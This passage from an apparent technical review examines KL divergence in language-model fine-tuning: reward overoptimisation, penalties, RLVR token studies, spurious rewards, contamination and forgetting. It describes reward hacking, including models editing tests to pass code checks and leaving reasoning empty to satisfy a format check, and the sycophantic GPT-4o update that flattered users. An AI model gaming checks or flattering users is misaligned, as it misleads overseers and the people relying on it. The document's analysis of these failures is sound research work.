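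A policy could also get a high gold rating despite an obvious fault. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained by an immediate-answer judge began with the same line. A judge that is shown only two stories for one prompt cannot detect this. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the immediate-answer side in 42, close to half. The advantage of immediate-answer judges may therefore partly reflect the gold judge's particular preferences.

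### High proxy reward at almost no divergence

Stopping early doesn't guarantee safety, because KL divergence doesn't limit the gain in a heavy-tailed reward. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

The argument by Kwa and colleagues compares a benefit with a cost. Suppose the base model earns a reward above *t* with a very small probability *q*, and a new policy does so with probability *c*/*t*. Its average reward rises by about *c* or more, because it earns at least *t* in a fraction *c*/*t* of its replies. The divergence is roughly

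$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{q}.$$

With an exponential tail, *q* is about $e^{-t}$, so log(1/*q*) is about *t* and the divergence stays near *c* however large *t* is. With a heavier tail, log(1/*q*) grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. If the extreme scores are errors, the proxy reward rises sharply with no gain in true reward, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

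Training might not find such a policy, since other policies also score highly. But Kwa and colleagues consider catastrophic Goodhart likely in several situations, such as when a developer caps the KL or holds it at a target value. Training can then raise the policy's score without increasing the KL by making its rare exploits more extreme, which may make its other responses worse.

Kwa and colleagues' evidence that existing reward models have light tails comes from two open models. They also searched for token strings that one of these models scored unusually highly. A policy that used the best string in 1% of its replies would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, so worse ones may exist.

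Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit if true reward has no maximum, true reward and the proxy's error are both light-tailed, and the two are independent. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold scores fell anyway. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments weren't independent of true reward, so the responses the proxy overrated most also tended to be bad.

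Developers can remove heavy tails by limiting the reward, for example to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues change the penalty instead. In their experiments, penalties based on Rényi divergence kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did.

Even with a bounded reward, a fine-tuned model can diverge only slightly from its base model and still do serious harm, if the harm is rare. Suppose the base model deletes a user's files in one task in a million, and the fine-tuned model does so in one in 1,000. That change adds only 0.006 nats to the divergence.

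### What a KL penalty can prevent

Developers have usually added a KL penalty to keep the text coherent, limit overoptimisation and prevent forgetting, according to Shah and colleagues. Researchers agree more about the first reason than the second. Sceptics argue that a penalised model can still adopt a strategy nobody wanted and carry it out in fluent prose.

Both sides are partly right, because a penalty on divergence from the base model can rule out nonsense and still leave cheating worthwhile. Suppose a model earns 1 for code that passes some tests and 0 otherwise, the base model cheats by editing the tests in one attempt out of 1,000, and the penalty is 0.05 per nat of divergence. Nonsense text might add 5 nats per token, so 1,000 tokens of it would incur a penalty of 250, far more than the maximum reward of 1. A model that always cheats could diverge by only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats,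 for a penalty of 0.35, which is well below the reward it earns.

At the optimum, cheats and honest solutions with the same reward become more likely by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the base model. If the base model solves a problem honestly in 40% of attempts, there would still be 400 honest solutions for every cheat. If it solves the problem honestly only once in a million attempts, there would be 1,000 cheats for every honest solution. A stronger penalty would make both rarer without changing the ratio. The penalty therefore protects well against cheating on problems that the base model can already solve, but poorly on those that developers most want training to teach it to solve.

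Gao and colleagues found evidence that supports the sceptics. At a given KL divergence from the base model, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at that divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

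Research on reasoning models, where a program usually checks the answer, has produced conflicting advice:

- *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement-learning recipe for long reasoning, drops the penalty because such models move far from their starting point anyway. It relies on a rule that checks the final answer to avoid the errors of a reward model.
- *APO* (2025) finds that a model that reasons about images learned faster and usually scored higher on a visual mathematics test without the penalty. But it did worse on general benchmarks, which the paper attributes to forgetting.
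- *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this.
- *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty, partly to limit overfitting to misleading rewards, but resets the reference model during training because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate and learning slows.

Much of this disagreement is about stability, and a penalty can stabilise training without making the reward more accurate. The visual-spatial study also describes a model that learned to leave its reasoning section empty, which satisfied the format check. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses contained extra pairs of reasoning markers with nothing between them.

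TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, has no KL penalty, and neither do the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Lambert, who helped develop TMax, reports that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Lambert argues that rewards checked by a program are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. Developers of agents now worry more about drift between the model being trained and the slightly older or numerically different copy that generates its responses.

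Resetting the reference model can make the reported KL small even when the model has moved far from its original base.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

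OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

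| Signal before launch | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Launch tests for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI released the update because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures in such trials and had trained the update partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery could do well in both training and the trial.

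The expert testers had noticed a change in tone close to the one that did the damage. But a new tone could equally have been an improvement, and OpenAI had no test to tell which it was. Neither account gives a KL figure, and one would not have shown whether the change was an improvement. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

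## Which changes carry the gain in reasoning training

Developers usually train models to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which can avoid rewarding flattery because a program checks the answers. The model attempts a problem several times, and the program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the model's code against tests. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

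GRPO then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the right ones score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so the reward doesn't indicate which tokens made the solution work. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

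### Where the trained model departs from its base

*Sparse but Critical* looks for the tokens that matter by comparing the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with RLVR. One was trained with SimpleRL, which constrains updates fairly tightly, and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Each trained model wrote solutions to problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. At every token, the researchers computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the trained model and the base, given the same preceding text. This measure ranges from 0 to 0.69 nats.

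Divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. It was highest on average at the start of a response, where a model commits to an approach, and rose again slightly near the end. Numerals and operators mostly stayed the same.

Even at positions where the models clearly differed, the trained model's most probable token was usually one the base model also ranked highly. It was among the base model's top three at over 90% of these positions for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO. At about 5% of these positions, DAPO's most probable token had a probability below 1% under the base model.

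Supervised fine-tuning on 42,000 example solutions changed the same base model far more. The fine-tuned model diverged from the base at many more positions, and its ranking of the likely tokens was less similar to the base model's.

### Swapping tokens between the models

The same training could have caused both the divergent tokens and the higher accuracy, so these measurements don't show that the tokens raised accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* tests whether they did by generating one response with two models.

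In a forward swap, the base model writes the response, but the trained model picks the next token wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold, between 0.03 and 0.1 for these models. After a set number of swaps, the base model finishes the response alone. In a reverse swap, the trained model writes the response and the base model picks the tokens at divergent positions. The table shows the number of swaps that changed a token and the accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

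| Test | Recipe | Whose tokens go in | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | Over 14% |
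| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | Under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained | 230 | 6.5% | About 5% | Over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0% | Under 4.5% |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only some of the tokens in the base model's responses and kept both models' weights, the problems and the sampling method the same. Putting in the divergent tokens raised the base model's accuracy to the trained model's level, although more than 90% of the tokens still came from the base model. Random swaps barely raised accuracy. If the divergent tokens had been a by-product of training, like a new greeting, putting them in would not have changed the base model's accuracy.

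Part of this result is true almost by definition, since swapping in the trained model's choices wherever the two models differ is bound to make the mixture behave much like the trained model. The experiment shows how few swaps are needed. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps, and the first few already helped, because an early choice affects everything written after it.

The reverse swaps are harder to interpret. With SimpleRL on AIME 2025, accuracy fell below 4%, lower than the base model's 5.3%, so some of the fall may come from interrupting one model's reasoning with another's words. The forward swaps don't have this problem, because such interruptions should lower accuracy, and accuracy rose.

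Neither kind of swap shows which of the divergent tokens produce the gain. Some of DAPO's 280 may determine whether the solution works, while others only change its wording. High divergence also doesn't reliably mark the tokens most worth training. When the researchers gave more weight to tokens whose probabilities had just changed a lot, average accuracy on three tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1%, but it rose almost as much, to 44.9%, when they gave more weight to tokens whose probabilities had changed little.

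### New ability or better odds

If the trained model mostly picks from the base model's top candidates, perhaps the base model could already solve these problems and training only made the solutions more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt has a probability of $1-(1-p)^k$ of solving it within *k* attempts.

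Pass@256 can fall while average accuracy rises. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average accuracy is 25.5%, and its pass@256 is about 96%. If training raises the first problem to 99% and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy rises to 49.5% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, grew. On a set of science and mathematics questions called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems.

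At the exact optimum of the penalised objective, the chance of a right answer goes up on every problem that the base model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so pass@k can't fall for any *k*. It did fall at large *k*, so these runs must have ended somewhere other than that optimum. Adding a KL penalty didn't fix this. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

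Yue and colleagues' other main argument is weaker. They found that the base model gives the trained model's solutions low perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the tokens are on average, and they conclude that the base model could already produce those solutions. But they tested only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a huge difference in the probability of the whole solution. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on 40 choices, each of which the base model makes 20% of the time. The chance of it making all 40 is about one in 10²⁸, so it would never write the solution in practice, yet those choices raise the perplexity by only 7%.

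ProRL (Liu et al., 2025) takes the opposite side, claiming in its title that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises the supporting argument that, with unfamiliar tasks and enough training time, a model can discover solutions that are new to it, which training then reinforces.

Later work suggests that the fall in pass@k results partly from which problems the training concentrates on. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a problem solved once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 100%. Further training on it can barely raise that figure, but can still make the model's responses less varied. They also followed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed 256 times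 out of 256. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell and the gains were hidden.

A model with a one in 500 chance of solving a problem would also fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so some of these "new" successes may be better luck in sampling. Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence by intervening on the training data. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard tests. Their full method, which gives most of its weight to such problems, raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, or three more problems out of 30. On three larger tests, the full method only matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point, though ordinary reinforcement learning fell below the base model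 on all three.

The same experiments show that divergence continues after improvement stops. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average accuracy on two hard tests went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *Sparse but Critical* measured a separate DAPO run on the same base model and found that divergence grew throughout training.

Other recent studies point both ways:

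- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raises both pass@1 and pass@256 above the base model's by adding guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond its limit. This fits with Yue and colleagues' finding that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base at every *k*. In both cases some of the new ability came from outside.
- Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of training. Its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more problems out of 128. They also trained classifiers to detect planted arithmetic mistakes from the model's activations, and these worked about equally well at every checkpoint. They conclude that training changed the model's outputs and left its internal picture of a mistake alone.
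- *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features with no measurable role in reasoning early in training and a significant one by the end, and treats them as evidence of new reasoning behaviour.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves small steps the model can already do, and that this lets it produce longer solutions it couldn't produce before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It solves the whole problem in 0.6% of attempts. Raising each step to 95% brings that to 60%. Someone looking at the steps would call this sharpening, though it would probably count as a new ability to anyone looking at the whole problem. KL divergence measures how much more likely the solution became, but people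 still have to decide how unlikely a solution must have been before training to count as new.

These studies used small models, and they don't establish a limit on what trained models can do. In 2026, trained models found proofs for mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Their base models could not have memorised these proofs, because nobody had written them yet, but we can't tell from this how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning.

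### Random and incorrect rewards

A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the reward was meant to teach. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including one assigned at random and one given only for answers that matched an incorrect label. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
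|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin-toss reward ignored the answer but still produced almost three-quarters of the gain in the first row, which casts doubt on whether the model learned mathematics from its correct answers. Llama and OLMo models given the same training mostly stayed flat or got worse under random and incorrect rewards, so the effect depended on something in Qwen.

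One candidate is writing Python while solving a problem, without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its responses before training, and answered correctly in 60.9% of those and 28.0% of the rest. Training with any of the rewards at first raised the share of responses containing Python to around 90% or more. Shao and colleagues then got the model to write Python without any training, by making every response open with a sentence proposing to use it, which raised the score by 15 points.

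Python use doesn't explain the whole gain, though. Rewarding incorrect answers only when the response contained no Python raised the score on MATH-500 just as much. When correct answers were rewarded, the model used Python more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words, which suggests that it learned something more from this reward.

Researchers still dispute why random rewards would strengthen any habit. GRPO limits how much a token's probability can change in one update. This limit, called clipping, is proportional to the token's current probability, so a common token can gain more than a rare one. Shao and colleagues think clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do. Without it, the results of random rewards varied by chance from run to run. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that the bias is too small to act as a learning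 signal, and report gains from random rewards in Llama models and QwQ, a relative of Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and describes it as unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the starting model affects how much a model gains from training, even when everything else is the same. The study took two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in midtraining, and trained both on identical stored responses with identical random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the responses, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. The test used newly generated arithmetic problems, so leaked answers can't explain the difference.

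With the other set of responses, the later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but its average gain across runs was only 4.5 points. The average is the fairer measure of what random rewards do, because their effect varies from run to run and picking the best run by its test score uses the correct answers.

### Base models scored too low

Many reported gains come partly from understating the base model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base model scores reported in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised scores. Most of the papers had significantly underreported them. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than its base model did when the base model was tested properly.

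The usual causes were the prompt, the sampling temperature, the limit on response length, and software that failed to find the answer in the model's response. Reinforcement learning can fix such problems by teaching the model the format of the test, but a better prompt would have fixed them without training.

In their follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues found an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards had. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the official chat template lowered the base model's score a lot. Much of the apparent gain from training recovered this loss.

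The control is to give the base model the same care as the trained one by trying several prompts, adding a few worked examples, and hand-checking some of the answers marked wrong.

### Test questions seen in pretraining

Wu and colleagues also suspected that Qwen had been trained on the MATH-500 test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

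Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen on those. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that spurious rewards had mainly helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis and looks for the mechanism in the model's layers. Mao and colleagues' gains on fresh arithmetic show that leaked questions can't be the full explanation, but the leaked questions still make MATH-500 a poor test of what Qwen learned.

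Wu and colleagues found that per-token KL between the model before and after training was lower on MATH-500 than on the new arithmetic. A large gain with little divergence could mean that training was efficient, with little excess change, but it would also be expected if the model already had the answers stored and needed only a small change to produce them.

### Decisive tokens in a misattributed gain

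The swap test would probably also reveal decisive tokens in the Qwen model trained with coin tosses. A few words at the start of a response that commit it to using Python would account for much of the gain, just as Shao and colleagues' added sentence did. The test would correctly identify which changes in the output raised the score, but not whether the reward had taught the model any mathematics.

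Divergence at decisive tokens therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that these choices produced the gain on these problems with this prompt. Even that claim requires grading the responses, because divergence alone doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. Divergence also doesn't show whether a better prompt would have led the base model to the same choices, or whether training weakened any of the model's old abilities.

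Leaked questions probably don't explain the whole gain for the models in *Sparse but Critical*. Wu and colleagues found that two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, given the first 60% of each problem, could complete 13% and 20% of AIME 2024 problems but none from AIME 2025. The swaps in *Sparse but Critical* worked on both years' problems. Comparisons with a coin-toss run and a carefully prompted base model would help show how much of the rise from 8% to 45% came from learning to reason.

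## Divergence as a predictor of lost abilities

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on one task while lowering its scores on tasks it could already do. Researchers call this loss "forgetting", and several studies have tested whether divergence from the base model predicts it. If it does, a large divergence is evidence against an overall improvement, even when the model got better at the new task.

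### The alignment tax

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But reinforcement learning lowered scores on two tests of reading comprehension, a test of choosing plausible endings, and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, meaning ability lost in making a model helpful or safe. When they mixed in updates that made ordinary pretraining text more likely, the losses shrank greatly and people liked the answers just as much, so most of the loss was not necessary for the improvement.

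*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reasoning model lost more of its general ability as it became safer, and treats some loss as inevitable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, reports only a marginal effect on general ability from adding synthetic alignment data during pretraining. Given such mixed results, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

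Training a model to reason can also lower some scores, though the measured drop depends on how researchers run the tests. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B, an assistant that can reason before it answers, with its pretrained base model. The assistant scored 79.7% on hard mathematics, against 26.9% for the base model. But it scored lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied puzzles (47.4% against 56.5%), and on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam (34.7% against 47.4%). The researchers had switched off its reasoning mode for these two tests. With it on, the MMLU-Pro score fell to 11.3%, which looks more like a mismatch between the model and the test format than a loss of knowledge.

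### A forgetting law measured on the new task

Nobody can test every old ability, so it would be useful to predict losses from the new task alone. Shenfeld and colleagues (ICLR 2026) propose doing this with the forward KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task's prompts.

They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by GRPO with no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

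They compared the best models from each method at the same new-task accuracy. Reinforcement learning left scores on old tasks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in scores on old tasks.

To look for the cause, they used the small network and digit task described earlier. They first trained the network on both digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on digits and measured how much worse it became at clothing. When they plotted this forgetting against forward KL on the digits, the reinforcement-learning runs and the supervised runs fell on a single curve, including supervised runs with two different sets of correct labels. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R²). The same kind of curve explained 71% in the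 language models, and they attribute the rest to measurement noise.

Other measures of change predicted forgetting on the digit task less well.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weight change, three versions | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Activation change, two versions | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Forward KL plausibly predicts lost abilities better than reverse KL, because it is large when a model abandons responses that its base often gave. But its lead is small, and the table covers only the digit task. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. In their runs, fewer weights changed because very small updates were lost to rounding in low-precision numbers. With higher precision, the models performed identically and the pattern disappeared.

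The oracle experiment provides stronger evidence than the fitted curve. When Shenfeld and colleagues used labels from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the base model, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on outputs from a reinforcement-learning model matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. The distribution the model learned therefore mattered more than the training algorithm. But the oracle labels probably also require smaller changes to the network's weights and activations, so the experiment doesn't prove that KL itself causes forgetting.

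In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on its own responses and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. An experiment on the chemistry questions tested these two differences separately, using four training methods that covered every combination. The two methods that trained on the model's own responses reached a given accuracy with less KL divergence from the base model and less forgetting than the other two, whether or not they used wrong answers.

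Under this law, if two models share a base and perform equally well on the new task, the one with more forward KL has probably lost more of its old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger shift on the new task should damage old abilities, and they haven't tested the law on the largest models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* finds that, in a model the same size as theirs, supervised fine-tuning disrupts more internal circuits than reinforcement learning does, though the model may learn the new task less fully with reinforcement learning.

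### Why the old task's own divergence matters more

The law uses divergence on one set of prompts to predict losses on another, but the mathematics only guarantees a link when both use the same prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, apply Pinsker's inequality to an old task. If its scores run from 0 to 1 and responses have at most *H* tokens, then

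$$\text{change in old score}\le\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\times\text{forward KL per token on the old task}}.$$

With 200-token responses, this limit excludes nothing once the divergence reaches 0.01 nats per token.

For prediction loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct continuation, the relationship can be exact. Suppose the model had learned an old task perfectly, so that its probabilities matched the true distribution of answers. The average rise in loss after fine-tuning is then

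$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{base}}}\big[\log p_{\text{base}}(y)-\log p_{\text{tuned}}(y)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{tuned}}),$$

as *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) points out. In this case any divergence on the old task makes predictions worse. But real models also memorise mistakes, and losing those can help. The same paper describes a model trained on noisy labels for which an update raised the loss on its old training examples by 1.99 while lowering the loss on new examples of the same task. Someone who measured only the training examples would have called this severe forgetting.

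*CRAFT* (2026) connects the new task to the old one through a sensitivity ratio. If a small weight change affects the old task's outputs *c* times as strongly as the new task's, a new-task KL of *k* nats corresponds to roughly *ck* nats on the old task. If *k* is 0.2, a ratio of 0.1 gives an old-task divergence of 0.02 nats, which limits the loss in performance to 10 points. A ratio of 10 gives 2 nats, which allows a total loss. The forgetting law could therefore hold well for one model and set of tasks, where the ratio stays about the same, but fail elsewhere.

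*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation* tested the law in a different setting, by fine-tuning assistants on invented news articles or biomedical documents. It compared KL on the training text with declines in instruction following and mathematics. The eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. They were all positive on news and mostly negative on biomedicine. But each used only six data points, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. These results are too noisy to refute the law, but they don't support using it as a general rule.

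The same researchers also tried penalising KL directly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score from 37.2% to 23.9%, while adding a penalty kept it at 36.2%. The 7-billion-parameter version's score fell from 49.9% to 24.5%, and the same penalty reduced the drop by only 3 points.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation* found a more consistent pattern in which abilities suffered. Instruction following, mathematics and programming fell most, and they had also improved most when developers turned the pretrained models into assistants. Across tests, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning seemed to push the assistants back towards the pretrained models they were built from. A model can therefore move away from its immediate base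 while moving closer to an older one, and the direction of that movement may predict which abilities it will lose better than the distance does.

### Reinforcement learning also forgets

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies made reinforcement learning look safer than it is, partly because they used old benchmarks that the models may have seen in pretraining. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images on five recent tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives three averages: accuracy on each task just after the model trained on it, accuracy on all five tasks at the end, and the final score on 11 general benchmarks, where the original model averaged 59.5%.

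| Method | Just after each task | After all five | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% | – |
| GSPO, a related method | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO, their own method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning still lowered the old scores the most, as Shenfeld and colleagues would expect, but they also fell noticeably under reinforcement learning. After training on all five tasks, the model trained by GRPO without a KL penalty scored 15.3% on navigation, below the 20.8% it scored before any training. Adding the penalty helped this model retain more, but across the three model sizes that Luo and colleagues tested, it consistently slowed learning without consistently raising final accuracy.

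CPO discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, on the theory that old behaviour is most sensitive to them. It produced much lower KL divergence on the old tasks than GSPO. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so CPO's benefit depended on which weights it protected, not just how many.

A model can forget even without switching tasks. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) splits a change in average accuracy into two parts, both based on the model's best success rate on each question at any checkpoint so far. The gain is how far this best rate exceeds the starting rate, and the unrecovered loss is how far the current rate has fallen below the best. The change in accuracy is the average gain minus the average loss.

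One experiment used successful responses from reinforcement-learning runs for supervised fine-tuning, either in their original order or shuffled. On competition mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ordered version gained 15.6 points and lost 7.9, for a net rise of 7.7. The shuffled version gained 14.0 and lost 3.6, for a net rise of 10.4. Sampling noise inflates both gains and losses by making some checkpoints look better than they were, but it should affect both versions. The ordered version lost more in all six combinations of model and subject.

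The data and the starting model were the same, so the order must explain the difference. In reinforcement learning, the model's current ability determines this order. Once the model always solves a problem, training on that problem stops, and the model may later get worse at it. On-policy training can therefore keep a model close to its base and still cause some forgetting. Shen and colleagues found that replaying earlier successes during reinforcement learning reduced this forgetting, with similar or better final accuracy.

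### Self-distillation gains and losses

Wang and colleagues report another case in which training on a model's own responses was not enough to protect its old abilities. They trained one model on mathematics using either GRPO or self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that is given more information guides the training on every token.

| Test | Before | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
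| AIME, competition mathematics | 32.7% | 44.7% | 56.4% |
| MATH-500 | 73.9% | 76.8% | 84.3% |
| BFCL, tool use | 76.3% | 78.3% | 77.7% |
| GPQA, advanced science | 62.9% | 62.8% | 58.7% |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 81.6% | 80.8% | 74.5% |

Self-distillation produced about twice GRPO's gain on AIME, but it lost 4.2 points on GPQA and 7.1 on the logic puzzles. Averaged over ten tests, the two models were almost equal, at 64.3% for self-distillation and 64.5% for GRPO. Which model improved more depends on whether the developer wants a mathematics specialist.

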